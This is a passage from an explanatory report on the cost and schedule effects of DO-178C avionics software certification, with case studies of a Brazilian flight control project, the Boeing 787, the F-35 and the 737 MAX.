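A Brazilian company used the model to plan flight control software that had to meet DO-178C Level A. Its engineers expected 140,000 lines of code. They scored the process as very inflexible because of certification and the tight deadline, and the team as poorly integrated because many members were new and a supplier was in another country. The scale factors added up to 20.07, so the exponent E was 1.11. At that value, doubling the program's size multiplies the effort by 2.16, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by almost 13.

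Several effort multipliers also raised the estimate. The company rated required reliability "very high", which adds 26 percent, and the need for documentation "very high", which adds 23 percent. Together these multiply the effort by 1.55, which is probably the closest COCOMO II comes to a cost multiplier for certification and is not far below Hilderman's 1.7. Product complexity added another 34 percent, but this comes from the flight controls themselves and would remain without any regulator.

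The project ran from June 2013 to December 2017.

| | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 140,000 | 170,000 |
| Person-months | 1,257 | 1,780 |
| Months | 30.6 | 54 |

The published error in effort is 40 percent; more exactly, the project took 42 percent more effort than estimated. The usual measure of error divides the difference by the actual effort rather than the estimate, which gives 29 percent.

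The paper suggests that COCOMO II may underrate the reviews, coverage analysis and independent checks that Level A requires. Program size and a compressed schedule could be a simpler explanation for the gap between estimated and actual effort. The program came to 170,000 lines, 30,000 more than expected. With that size, the same equation gives about 1,560 person-months, which closes more than half of the gap. The estimate also left out the model's 14 percent penalty for a compressed schedule, although the company planned to finish in 85 percent of the normal time. Adding the penalty brings the result to about 1,780 person-months, almost exactly the actual effort.

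That match is partly luck, since a project that takes 54 months did not really have a compressed schedule. Still, this case is only weak evidence that certification costs more than COCOMO II allows for, because much of the error in the original estimate came from misjudging the program's size, which can happen on any software project.

The record is more useful as a check on the productivity rates. The company spent 270,560 hours on 170,000 lines, or about five lines per eight-hour day, which is toward the lower end of Rockwell Collins's Level A range. GrammaTech, which sells code analysis tools, gives the same rate for safety-critical software in *Making Safety-Critical Software Development Affordable with Static Analysis* (2023) and credits it to Benediktsson's work from 2000. However, a US supplier wrote the low-level platform software for the Brazilian project, and it is unclear whether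 the published lines and hours both include the supplier's share.

### Dollars per line

Many people quote the cost of safety-critical software in dollars per line. *Embedded software costs $15-$40 per line* (Koopman, 2010) gives that range for ordinary embedded software, and Koopman raised it to $25 to $50 in 2015. Ganssle puts commercial firmware (software built into a device) at $20 to $40 a line, from specification to shipping. He reports that most commentators think Level A software costs about twice as much, so he puts the best avionics software at $80 a line.

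The Space Shuttle's flight software is the usual example of the high-cost extreme. Ganssle calls it the most expensive code ever written, at about $1,000 a line, a figure he credits to Alan Davis's 1995 book *201 Principles of Software Development*. On his figures, a line of Shuttle code cost 25 to 50 times as much as a line of commercial firmware. He puts the Shuttle code's error rate at about one bug per 400,000 lines.

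The Shuttle record shows how much a customer was once willing to pay for nearly faultless code, but that ratio isn't a cost multiplier for any integrity level. Nobody built the Shuttle's software a second time to an ordinary standard, and the figure comes without a breakdown of what NASA's money bought. The Shuttle was also a small fleet of unique spacecraft, so its developers could not spread the cost over hundreds of aircraft.

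The most often repeated figure for certified avionics is $100 per line of code. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, a survey of a program-checking tool by its lead developer and two colleagues, derive it from the familiar 3 to 12 lines a day and "typical US aerospace engineering costs". At $100 a line, that output would cost $300 to $1,200 a day. If an engineer costs $1,000 a day, to take an illustrative figure, each line costs $83 to $333, and $100 fits only a project near the fast end of the range.

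Older versions of the figure come from companies with products to sell. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* cites Real-Time Innovations for a cost on the order of $100 a line "in some cases." The company's products connect the systems on an aircraft so that customers don't have to write that software themselves. In *Coverity*, a white paper, Uchenick, a sales engineer at the software company Synopsys, gives $25 to $100 a line for typical DO-178 certification and warns that scrutiny of the most critical code can double it, but he names no source. His $100 is the top of the typical range and covers only certification, whereas Dantas and colleagues use $100 as the whole cost of producing a line at Level A.

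The origin of the "$25 million" figure is even less certain. Dantas and colleagues write that full Level A certification of a complex avionics system costs more than $25 million and typically takes at least five years. *DO-178C and DO-254*, a vendor's blog post (Aubert, 2026), puts the average Level A software program at €18 to €25 million and attributes the figure to "a 2025 RTCA benchmark". Siemens's magazine *Engineer Innovation* gives a similar figure, but for certifying whole aircraft. It puts the cost at $1 million for a type with three seats or fewer and $25 million for another class. Someone may have applied the aircraft figure to software, though the match could equally be a coincidence.

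A cost of $25 million is plausible for a large program. The Brazilian project, with 170,000 lines, would have cost that much at $92 an hour, or $147 a line. At the same price per line, a 50,000-line program would cost about $7.4 million, so $25 million makes little sense as a standard price for Level A.

Cost per line is a poor measure because the number of lines is partly a matter of choice. According to Ganssle's article on Toyota's engine software, NASA's investigators wrote of more than 280,000 lines, while an expert witness counted over a million lines of C source code. Dividing the same budget by those two counts would give costs per line that differ by a factor of more than three.

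Cost per line can also make inefficient work look efficient. If one team solves a problem in 1,000 lines and another needs 2,000, the second team may spend more money and still report a lower cost per line. Automatic code generators can produce thousands of lines in seconds, which makes a project look productive however long the requirements or tests took. The Brazilian company used such a generator. Koopman warns that teams with a high number of lines per day are generally cutting corners.

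Program size also distorts the comparison. With the Brazilian project's exponent, each line of a 170,000-line program costs about 14 percent more than a line of a 50,000-line program, all else being equal. Solcept expects effort per line to rise again for very small programs, because a company has to write the same plans and process documents for them.

### A defensible range

For a company that already has disciplined practices, the best estimate is that Level A software costs two to three times as much as the same software without certification. Ganssle's factor of two, Solcept's 2.3 and the 2.0 to 2.7 from Koopman's ordinary rates are all in that range. Hilderman's figures and the COCOMO II multipliers are below it, while Rockwell Collins's milder model is well above it, at 4.4 to 6.4 for Level B alone. A cautious planner would therefore allow for a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to 6.

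A company with hardly any process can expect to pay more, perhaps five to nine times its usual cost, because it must first pay for structured development. Level A software costs between 1.5 and 8 times as much as Level D, and the published evidence doesn't support a narrower range. The upper half of that range is probably due in part to the difficulty of Level A software.

Several of these estimates rely on the same figures. Rockwell Collins built one of its models by adding to Hilderman's percentages. Solcept drew on both sources and took its hours per line from Rockwell Collins's productivity rates. Dantas and colleagues gave the same rates 17 years later. Much of the apparent agreement therefore depends on the original figures being right. The estimate of two to three times also combines Koopman's rates for ordinary software with Rockwell Collins's rates for certified software, and the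 two may not include the same hours.

An industry-wide average also cannot be calculated, because Hayhurst and colleagues could not establish the amount of software that companies develop at each level. The Brazilian project is the only Level A program covered here with published hours and line count, and nobody has built the same flight controls at Level D for comparison.

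## How certification work delays aircraft programs

Software that takes three times the effort need not take three times as long, because a company can put more people on it. COCOMO II, the cost model that the Brazilian company used for its flight control software, has a second equation that turns effort into calendar time. The online reference MSDBOK gives its form:

Months = C × Effort^F

F = D + 0.2 × (E − B)

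Effort is in person-months, E is the exponent from the effort equation, and B is 0.91, the value of E when all five scale factors are zero. With the model's standard settings, C is 3.67 and D is 0.28. The Brazilian project had an E of 1.11, so its F was 0.32, and the equation gives 36 months for the 1,257 person-months in the plan. The company intended to finish in 85 percent of that time, so it estimated 30.6 months.

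An exponent of 0.32 is close to a cube root, so doubling the effort lengthens a project by 25 percent, and multiplying the effort by eight nearly doubles its length. The table applies this exponent to a hypothetical program that would take 600 person-months without certification.

| Cost multiplier | Person-months | Months | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no certification) | 600 | 28 | 21 people |
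| 2 | 1,200 | 35 | 34 people |
| 3 | 1,800 | 40 | 45 people |
| 6 | 3,600 | 50 | 71 people |

If certification triples the effort, it adds a year to a project that would otherwise take a little over two years, provided the team more than doubles. If the company can't find the extra engineers and keeps the team at 21, the same work takes about 85 months.

The Brazilian project took longer than the equation predicts. It used 42 percent more effort than planned, which should have added about 12 percent to the schedule, but it took 54 months, 76 percent longer than planned. Part of that overrun comes from the ambitious plan, but the equation gives only 40 months even for the 1,780 person-months the company actually used. The team averaged about 33 people, compared with 41 in the plan. The published figures don't show whether the company was short of engineers or its engineers were waiting for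 someone else.

### The critical path

The equation also treats the software as the whole project. In an aircraft program, software is one of many parallel jobs, and the finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks. Jobs off that chain have some slack. If a team would finish the cabin lighting software six weeks before anyone needs it, four more weeks of testing would cost money but wouldn't delay the program. The same extra time on the flight controls could delay the first flight by four weeks.

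Assurance work is often on the critical path because much of it comes late. Testers can't finish verifying object code that programmers are still changing. Coverage analysis depends on the test results, and the FAA's final review depends on the complete evidence. Engineers may therefore not discover a missing trace link or an untested branch until the aircraft is nearly built and the software appears to work, which leaves little time to resolve the problem.

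Starting earlier helps only if the requirements are settled. The elevator limit, for example, shrinks as airspeed rises. If the aerodynamics team decides in the third year that the limit must also depend on the flap setting, a programmer might change the code in an afternoon. But the change makes some of the evidence from the first two years obsolete, so the software team has to revise the requirements, get someone else to review them, update the links, write new test cases, rerun some of the old ones and measure coverage again.

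Managers also can't always recover the time by adding staff. Twenty reviewers can read twenty documents at once, but none can start before an author has written something. New staff have to learn the system from people who are already behind schedule. Test equipment can also be a bottleneck. On the F-35 fighter, the program office redirected more than $100 million in unearned incentive fees to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, for better software laboratories. That figure comes from *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

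To tell whether certification delayed a program, it is useful to ask whether the aircraft could have flown or entered service sooner if nobody had required the evidence. Software that crashes isn't ready even if no regulator is involved, so the time spent fixing it isn't a certification delay. This test gives very different results for the two aircraft programs below.

### The 787's brake controls

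Boeing's 787 Dreamliner was due to make its first flight in the summer of 2007. In July 2008 it still had not flown, and the head of the program, Pat Shanahan, told journalists at the Farnborough air show that the latest problem was verifying the software in the brake control system. Reuters quoted him as saying, "It's not that the brakes don't work, it's the traceability of the software."

Hydro-Aire, a unit of the American engineering company Crane, wrote that software as a subcontractor to a General Electric (GE) aerospace business that Boeing had hired. According to Shanahan, Crane had to rewrite parts of the software so that it could be verified for certification.

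Writing a missing requirement after the code exists means working out what the programmer had in mind. If the code is tangled, it may well be quicker to write the requirement first and then write new code to meet it. Reuters does not give Crane's reasons, and the company's officials at the show declined to comment.

By Boeing's account, this delay comes closer than any other in this section to being purely about certification. That account does not establish whether the brakes worked in every situation, which the missing evidence should have helped to show. Crane does not appear to have published what it found during the rewriting, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the work fixed a fault or only completed the documentation.

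It is also unclear how much the brakes delayed the program. Shanahan kept to the existing schedule that day, which had the first flight in the fourth quarter of 2008 and the first delivery in the third quarter of 2009, so the brake software was using up slack but had not yet moved those dates. A clearer example of lost slack from the same briefing was the main fuselage of the fourth aircraft, which was two to three weeks late. This did not directly threaten the flight tests, but Shanahan complained of "eating margin I don't want to eat."

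Crane's spending on engineering across its aerospace business rose from $14 million in the first quarter of 2007 to $33 million in the third quarter of 2008. Those totals include other programs, so the increase of $19 million a quarter doesn't show how much the brake software cost, or how much of that cost came from traceability.

The companies then disagreed over who should pay for further work. Crane said it would finish a system that met the original requirements in the second quarter of 2009, but that Boeing had since changed aircraft requirements that affected the brakes. It maintained that it did not have to do the additional development without customer funding, and warned investors that the cost could be material. But Boeing and GE told FlightGlobal that development of the initial system was already complete and that it "can fly today". GE added that the changes Crane described would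 come later, in production aircraft.

The companies settled in late 2009. According to a Crane statement carried by CIOL, Crane received $18.9 million for its claims, its supply contract moved from GE to Boeing, and it resumed work on a modified version of the brake control system, this time with funding. Crane could now deal directly with Boeing, which was changing the requirements.

The public dispute was about changed requirements, and Crane's statement doesn't divide the $18.9 million between old work and new, so the sum can't be treated as the cost of bad traceability. It is also about the same size as the rise in a single quarter's engineering spending. If the brakes accounted for much of that rise, Crane must have paid a good deal of the cost itself.

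### Flight controls and the 787's other delays

Software had already delayed the 787 once. In September 2007 Boeing postponed the first flight by three to four months, to between mid-November and mid-December. Mike Bair, who then ran the program, named Honeywell's flight control software as one of the two main reasons.

FlightGlobal reported a fuller explanation that month from Honeywell's finance chief, Dave Anderson. The software was being integrated with the rest of the aircraft, and that work needed stable requirements. Anderson's comments suggested that Boeing had finished defining the flight control system late, which delayed the software. The head of Rockwell Collins said much the same about the pilots' controls, which his company supplied. Both men had a reason to blame the customer, but they worked for separate companies and described the same cause, and neither blamed certification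 in these comments.

Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, praised Honeywell for adding hundreds of people to the work. Anderson expected to deliver soon, now that the design was final. The extra staff probably helped, but they could not have finished verifying the flight control software until Boeing had defined the system.

Certification probably made the late definition more expensive, since each change to a Level A function requires a good deal of evidence. But Honeywell would have had to write and integrate the software for the final design in any case. There is no public figure for how many of the lost weeks were spent on evidence rather than on making the system work.

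The other main reason for the September 2007 delay was a shortage of fasteners, the bolts and pins that hold an airframe together. Boeing had assembled the first aircraft with thousands of temporary fasteners, and because the records were poor, its workers had to trace and replace them one by one. This suggests that records of physical work can be as expensive to reconstruct as records of software.

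Further delays followed, and most had little to do with software. By July 2008, the first delivery had slipped about 15 months, from May 2008 to the third quarter of 2009. Reuters attributed three major production delays to parts shortages and unfinished work from suppliers. When Shanahan raised the brake problem, he also said that the middle of the first aircraft's fuselage needed more work and that the wing was still short of parts. The 787 first flew in December 2009, after a strike by Boeing's machinists and the discovery that the structure where the wings meet the fuselage needed reinforcing.

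No source divides the delay among these causes, and an exact division isn't possible for jobs that run in parallel. If Honeywell had delivered on time in 2007, the fasteners alone might have kept the aircraft on the ground just as long, and fully traceable brake software in July 2008 would not have ended the parts shortages. Boeing had announced all of the 15-month slip before Shanahan mentioned the brakes, so the traceability problem can't have caused that delay, although it may have made it harder to recover.

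### The F-35

Much of the F-35's code handles sensors, weapons and maintenance rather than keeping the aircraft in the air. The program is still often cited as a warning about the cost of safety-critical software, usually because it has so much code. GAO has put the total at more than 24 million lines, including ground systems, which is about 140 times as many as in the Brazilian flight controls. The F-35 also follows military airworthiness rules, so the FAA's reviews and the civil approval process described earlier do not affect its schedule.

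The F-35 program released its original combat software late, in blocks that each added functions. The Pentagon finished the last phase of the original development program in March 2024, more than a decade behind schedule. GAO attributes the program's delays and cost growth mainly to inadequate knowledge and to "concurrency", the decision to build aircraft in quantity while engineers were still developing and testing the design.

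Two upgrades followed. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion package, gives the aircraft a faster main computer, more memory and the software to use them. Block 4 adds weapons, radar improvements and other functions, many of which need TR-3. GAO reported in September 2025 that TR-3 was about three years late and Block 4 at least five years late, even though the program had by then decided to deliver only some of the 66 Block 4 capabilities it had promised. Block 4's estimated cost had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021 and may have risen further since.

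The causes that program officials gave GAO for the TR-3 delay are a mixture of hardware and software:

| Part of TR-3 | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Main computer | An immature design; the supplier delivered too few units, late and with quality problems |
| New sensor system that gives the pilot an all-round view | Still in testing, with completion expected in 2026 |
| Software | Unstable on the ground and in flight, with faults in the radar and cockpit displays |

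Test pilots found that the TR-3 software did not start up reliably, because of a combination of software and hardware flaws. More documentation would not have fixed this. The 787's brakes had the opposite problem, in that Boeing believed their software worked but could not yet trace it.

The Pentagon at first refused to accept aircraft without working TR-3 software, so Lockheed Martin finished them and parked them. With potentially more than 100 aircraft waiting, the program decided in July 2024 to accept them with a reduced version of the software that could not support combat. It withheld about $5 million per aircraft until the company met certain conditions, such as showing that the weapons worked. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 aircraft on these terms, and none remained in long-term parking. This ended the delivery delay and gave the military aircraft it could use for training, but it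 was still waiting for the combat capability it had ordered.

Parts shortages also delayed deliveries. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, compared with 61 days the year before. GAO names TR-3 as the primary cause, but in February 2025 the last stage of the production line was short of more than 4,000 parts, twice the historic average. Only about 1,600 of those shortages involved TR-3 hardware. A flap on the front of the wing had been holding up production since 2023.

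Test results provide more information about the software itself. *F-35 Lightning II*, the fiscal year 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), compares the last three software versions written for the older TR-2 computers.

| Version | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
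| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not yet released | No |

The middle version came out on time only with fewer functions than planned. The last version had spent more than 45 months in flight testing without reaching operational squadrons. In February 2024 the operational testers stopped testing it because of critical deficiencies and poor stability, and they resumed only limited testing in October.

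During fiscal year 2025 the testers filed 17 deficiency reports on that version, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E takes this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything. Too little assurance work seems to have caused delay here. Regression testing is slow, but the civil evidence chain makes it hard to avoid because trace links show which tests a change affects. A program that skips it may save a few weeks on each iteration but then need ten more iterations. The F-35's hardware was also late, so the program doesn't prove that stricter rules would have been faster overall, but it is a poor example to support the claim that verification makes aircraft software late.

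The F-35's newer TR-3 computers have done no better than the older TR-2 ones. TR-3 was first meant to run what TR-2 already ran, but DOT&E judged its latest software unsuitable for dedicated operational testing. By the end of September 2025, the US services had received 158 aircraft with TR-3, none of them capable of combat.

Less public information is available for 2026. GAO finished its annual review of F-35 production and modernization in June, but the Pentagon ruled that it contained controlled unclassified information, a label that restricts distribution without making a document secret. According to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026), this was the first time in more than 20 years that the public could not read the review, although Congress's defense committees received it. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*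 (Allison, 2026) reported that Britain, which flies the aircraft, had not seen the review by September. The September 2025 figures for TR-3 and Block 4 are therefore the latest that GAO has made public.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time in which US F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 percent in 2025. Air Force officials blamed the most recent drop partly on new aircraft that the program had accepted without finished software, and partly on scarce parts and corrosion work.

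Long delays are common among American weapons, including those with far less software. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, puts the average expected time from the start of a major program to its first usable capability at just over 12 years. Officials from some of the programs told GAO that immature technology, software deficiencies or poor test results had delayed them. When a program is delayed after a poor test result, the cause is usually the further work the system needs rather than the testing itself.

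## Why changing certified software is expensive

Certification continues to cost money after a product enters service because the evidence covers only one exact version of the software. Recertification is the work of renewing that evidence and the approval after a change to the software or the hardware it runs on.

Suppose airlines report that the elevator limit described earlier is slightly too strict at some airspeeds, and a programmer corrects it by changing ten lines. Engineers start with a change impact analysis, which identifies everything the change could affect. Next they revise and review the requirement and its links, as they did during development. The compiler then produces a new executable, in which even untouched functions may have different memory addresses or run at slightly different speeds. Testers therefore check the new limit and run regression tests on functions that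 should not have changed. They measure coverage again, at least for the affected code. The company records which files, compiler and settings produced the new version. The regulator or its delegate reviews the change, and mechanics load the approved version onto each aircraft.

A detailed public account of impact analysis comes from outside aviation. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India at a company that makes industrial control systems. Its software has more than a million lines of code and meets SIL 2 of IEC 61508, which requires engineers to determine which modules a modification affects and which earlier safety activities they must repeat. Before committing changed code, the company's developers answer twelve questions on a form, including which versions contain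 the problem, which documents need revising and which tests to run again. The completed forms become part of the safety case that the company presents to an outside assessor.

Engineers' estimates of the average time for one impact analysis ranged from five minutes to two days, and the most common answer was four to six hours. One senior engineer's rule of thumb was that a normal fix takes about a person-week, including a tenth of that time for the impact analysis. The engineers found it easier to work out how a change affected the source code than how it affected requirements, documents and tests. Some of this effort would be needed anyway, since a senior developer said the exploratory work would take almost as long without the formal analysis.

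The same ten-line change also costs more late in a project. While engineers at this company are still writing new features, they cover the work with one comprehensive analysis. Once they declare the code complete and begin formal verification, every correction needs its own analysis.

### The price of ten lines

A simple formula shows why small changes are so expensive for their size:

Cost of a release = F + V × lines changed

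F is the fixed cost of issuing any new version, including the regression tests, the version records and the regulator's review. V is the cost of specifying, writing and checking each changed line. The table uses an invented F of $200,000 and a V of $150, which is close to the earlier estimate for the Brazilian flight control project.

| Lines changed | Total cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $201,500 | $20,150 |
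| 100 | $215,000 | $2,150 |
| 1,000 | $350,000 | $350 |
| 10,000 | $1,700,000 | $170 |

In this example, each line of the ten-line fix costs 134 times as much as a line of the original program. F depends mainly on the size and integrity level of the whole program, because the regression tests cover functions the programmer didn't change. Dividing the program into parts that a regulator can approve separately would reduce F. V is probably also higher for a fix than for new code, since the programmer must first understand the existing code.

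Changing one line of avionics code is often said to cost $1 million and take a year. Aviation Today (2017) reported this figure from a conference where Robert Hickey, an official at the US Department of Homeland Security, argued that airlines could not afford to patch every security flaw. The article gives no breakdown, integrity level or baseline. The figure makes sense only as an estimate of F, because a second line in the same release would not cost another million. At an illustrative $1,000 per person-day, $1 million would pay for 1,000 person-days, which is 200 times the person-week that the engineer in the control-system study gave for a normal fix. The two figures are hard to compare, because that week probably leaves out most of the testing and approval of the release.

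### Fixes that wait

Under this formula, owners save money by combining changes. In the example, ten separate releases of ten lines each would cost about $2 million, while one release containing all ten fixes would cost $215,000. If the next planned release is 18 months away, issuing a fix now saves money only if the defect costs the owner more than about $11,000 a month. This calculation is dangerous when the defect puts passengers at risk and the owner counts only its own costs.

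Boeing postponed a software fix to the 737 MAX to combine it with other work. The aircraft was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, disagreed. According to the US House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX, the software tied this alert to an optional display, so the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. Boeing missed the problem when it tested the software in 2015 and found it in August 2017. It planned to correct the problem in 2020, when it would introduce the larger MAX 10. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the delay.

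Boeing drafted a notice to airlines about the defective alert but never sent it. By the time a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the defect. The FAA later said its safety regulations did not require the alert, but that the alert had to work once it was part of the approved design. Recertification costs may explain why Boeing wanted to combine the fix with other changes, but not why it didn't tell its customers about the defect.

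Owners can also handle a known defect by changing procedures. A software counter in the Boeing 787's generator controls would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, which could cut off the aircraft's AC electricity. In 2015 an FAA airworthiness directive required airlines to switch the power off periodically while Boeing prepared new software. Such an instruction is quick to issue, but it works only if people follow it every time.

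The cost per vehicle also depends on how many vehicles receive the update. If a railway corrects the onboard train-control software on 200 trains, the $200,000 fixed cost in the example comes to $1,000 per train. The railway may also have to take each train out of service to install the update, and test it with trackside equipment from another supplier. A carmaker that sends an update over the air to a million cars pays 20 cents per car and needs no workshop visits. It therefore has much less reason to let fixes accumulate, but it must still do the assurance work. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which many countries apply to new cars, a manufacturer must assess whether an update affects the vehicle's approval, and must go back to the approval authority if it does.

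### Old processors and new ones

The cost of recertification also keeps old tools and hardware in use. A new compiler can turn the same source code into different object code, which makes the old test results unreliable as evidence. A new operating system or processor can change how long each task takes. A company may therefore keep a 15-year-old compiler and stockpile the matching chips, even when better replacements are cheap.

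Aviation companies can't stay with single-core processors forever, because they have little influence over what chipmakers produce. Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* that carmakers, phone makers and data centers now drive the market. Those customers want multicore processors, which run several programs at once on separate cores. Wind River (2024), which sells operating systems for avionics, says one reason to switch to multicore is that fast single-core processors are getting harder to find.

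The cores on one chip usually share memory and the connections to it, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another. Suppose a flight control task must finish within 10 milliseconds and takes 6 when it runs alone. If a navigation program on the next core is using the memory heavily, the task might take 11 and miss its deadline, even though its code hasn't changed. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) calls a path for such effects an interference channel. Applicants should identify these channels, show that they have dealt with the interference, and verify that all the programs running together do not need more than the chip can supply. Chipmakers keep the internal mechanisms proprietary, so the FAA considers simulation less likely to reveal errors than tests on the actual processor in its final configuration.

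The guidance applies when at least two cores are active and any of the software or hardware is at Level A, B or C. Sharp and colleagues count ten objectives at Levels A and B and six at Level C. At Level C, a company may skip the interference analysis if the safety analysis does not require strict separation between programs, but skipping it restricts how the company can test them. If the company later activates another core or adds a program at one of these levels, it should check again whether the guidance applies.

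Multicore processors took about 20 years to reach aircraft. IBM introduced the first in 2001, and certification authorities published an initial position paper in 2014 and a revised one in 2016. EASA issued formal guidance, *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors*, in 2022, and the FAA followed in 2024. Sharp and colleagues name unpredictable timing as a key reason for the delay. The industry also needed methods of showing that a safety-critical task would finish on time. British military regulators still treat multicore processors as novel in safety-critical uses. The FAA's guidance leaves out simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several streams of instructions at once, because the agency thinks neither industry nor regulators know enough about certifying it.

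### The changed product rule

Regulators face a similar problem with whole aircraft. An aircraft's certification basis is the set of regulations it must meet, each as it stood on a particular date. If every modified aircraft had to meet every current regulation, a manufacturer that wanted new engines might also have to redesign the doors and the cockpit. But without any such requirement, manufacturers could keep building to the rules of the 1960s.

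The FAA's changed product rule is meant to apply the latest requirements to changed products "to the greatest extent practicable," according to the agency's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026). The manufacturer lists its changes, and the FAA decides whether they are significant. If they are, the changed product must generally meet the regulations in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer may keep an older version of a regulation for areas that the change does not affect, or where meeting the latest version would add little to safety or be impractical.

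These exceptions give manufacturers a reason to keep modifications small. A manufacturer that doesn't change the cockpit can keep its old design and evidence, and its customers can keep their existing pilot training. If it improves part of the cockpit, that part may fall under newer rules that the rest of the design can't meet. Making only the required changes may therefore be the safest choice for the budget.

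The 737 has gone through many such changes since the FAA certified the first one in 1967. The MAX was the thirteenth model, and Boeing listed 201 significant differences between it and the previous generation. After the two MAX crashes, an international panel of regulators reviewed how the FAA had applied the rule to the flight controls. According to the House Transportation Committee, the panel found that the process worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how the systems worked together.

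The rule is under review. The FAA chartered an advisory committee in April 2024 to consider new regulations and guidance, and the committee produced the *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026). Separately, the FAA has proposed changes to its design rules for airliners that would reduce the need for exemptions and special conditions. The agency expects this to make new and changed aircraft cheaper and quicker to certify, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation notice.

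### The 737's crew alerts

Every current Boeing airliner except the 737 has a central alerting system that shows pilots written messages about faults, ranks them by urgency and recommends what to do. The 737 uses an older arrangement of warning lights, sounds and panels. In 2012 Boeing engineers realized that the MAX would have many new or revised alerts, which made the plane subject to the latest alerting regulation, and that the old arrangement would not comply.

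Boeing asked for an exception, arguing that compliance was impractical. AviationPros' *Boeing pushed FAA to relax 737 MAX certification requirements for crew alerts*, a *Seattle Times* investigation, reports that the company put the cost at more than $10 billion in 2013 dollars. That sum covered the redesign and new training and documentation for 75,000 pilots and many mechanics and engineers, so airlines would have paid part of it. The FAA accepted the argument in April 2014.

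Boeing's $10 billion estimate is doubtful. Divided among the pilots alone, it comes to more than $133,000 each. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that studied the question for the FAA, noted that $10 billion could pay for developing an entire new airplane, and concluded that the FAA had no effective way to evaluate the figure. AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10* (2022) also gives MITRE's own estimate that a completely new certification would add about $750 million to the cost of a derivative aircraft. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Boeing's includes costs to airlines. Boeing also had an obvious interest in a high number. In its 2012 presentation, engineers asked the finance staff for help on "how to structure our cost story."

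MITRE called the exception a critical link in the chain of events that led to the crashes. It argued that new alerts would have required simulator training anyway, so Boeing would have had no reason to limit what it disclosed about MCAS, the flight control software that caused both crashes. This account is plausible, but nobody can test it.

In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying any airliner without a modern alerting system. Congress expected the FAA to approve the remaining MAX models before then. The FAA did not, and in December 2022 Boeing had more than 1,000 orders for the MAX 7 and MAX 10, according to Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Back Key Boeing 737 MAX Certification Deadline Waiver* (2022). Congress then exempted every aircraft whose manufacturer had applied for certification before December 27, 2020.

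In return, Congress required two improvements to all MAX aircraft: an additional, calculated measure of the angle of attack, and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Under the U.S. Code, Boeing has to pay for them, and the deadlines depend on when the FAA certified the MAX 10.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2026 | FAA certifies the MAX 7 |
| October 20, 2026 | FAA certifies the MAX 10 |
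| October 2027 | FAA may no longer approve a newly built MAX without the improvements |
| October 2029 | Nobody may operate a MAX without them |

The August date comes from Gulf News' *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026), and the October 2026 date comes from Airways Magazine's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*, which reports 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 alone. The retrofit is itself a recertification project. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the agency plans to evaluate the design changes for the other MAX models and then monitor airlines as they modify aircraft already in service.

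The improvements bring the cockpit closer to the current standard but do not fully meet it. If Congress had refused the exemption, Boeing would have had to redesign the MAX 10's alerts or abandon the aircraft. The compromise improves earlier MAX models, which a rule for new designs would not have done, but it also keeps the basic 1960s arrangement in production.

### The case for leaving software alone

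Changing software that works is risky because changes can introduce faults, as they did in the HETE-2 satellite's paddle check and the F-35's delayed software version. Neither case shows how often changes to certified software cause faults, but both show why regression testing is worth paying for.

Old software also has a service record. When Boeing asked for the exception, it pointed to 321 million flight hours on the 737 up to 2011. Airlines were flying about 6,400 737s, and Boeing argued that pilots moving between old and new models would be safer if both had the same alerts. MITRE found no evidence that derivative aircraft had been less safe than completely new designs and advised against a time limit on deriving new models from old ones.

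But a service record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if a component had never failed in 321 million hours, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about once in 107 million hours, while the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is once in a billion. The 737's alerts also played a part in three crashes between 2005 and 2009 that killed 218 people, according to AviationPros. Boeing fixed the particular problem after each crash, which MITRE's analysts described as patching an inadequate system. The FAA did not require airlines to install two of the three fixes on older aircraft.

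A service record also applies only to the conditions in which the software was used. The Boeing 737 MAX combined the old alerts with new flight control software, and in both crashes one faulty sensor set off several warnings at once while that software pushed the nose down. Millions of uneventful flight hours on earlier models provided little evidence of how pilots would cope with that combination.

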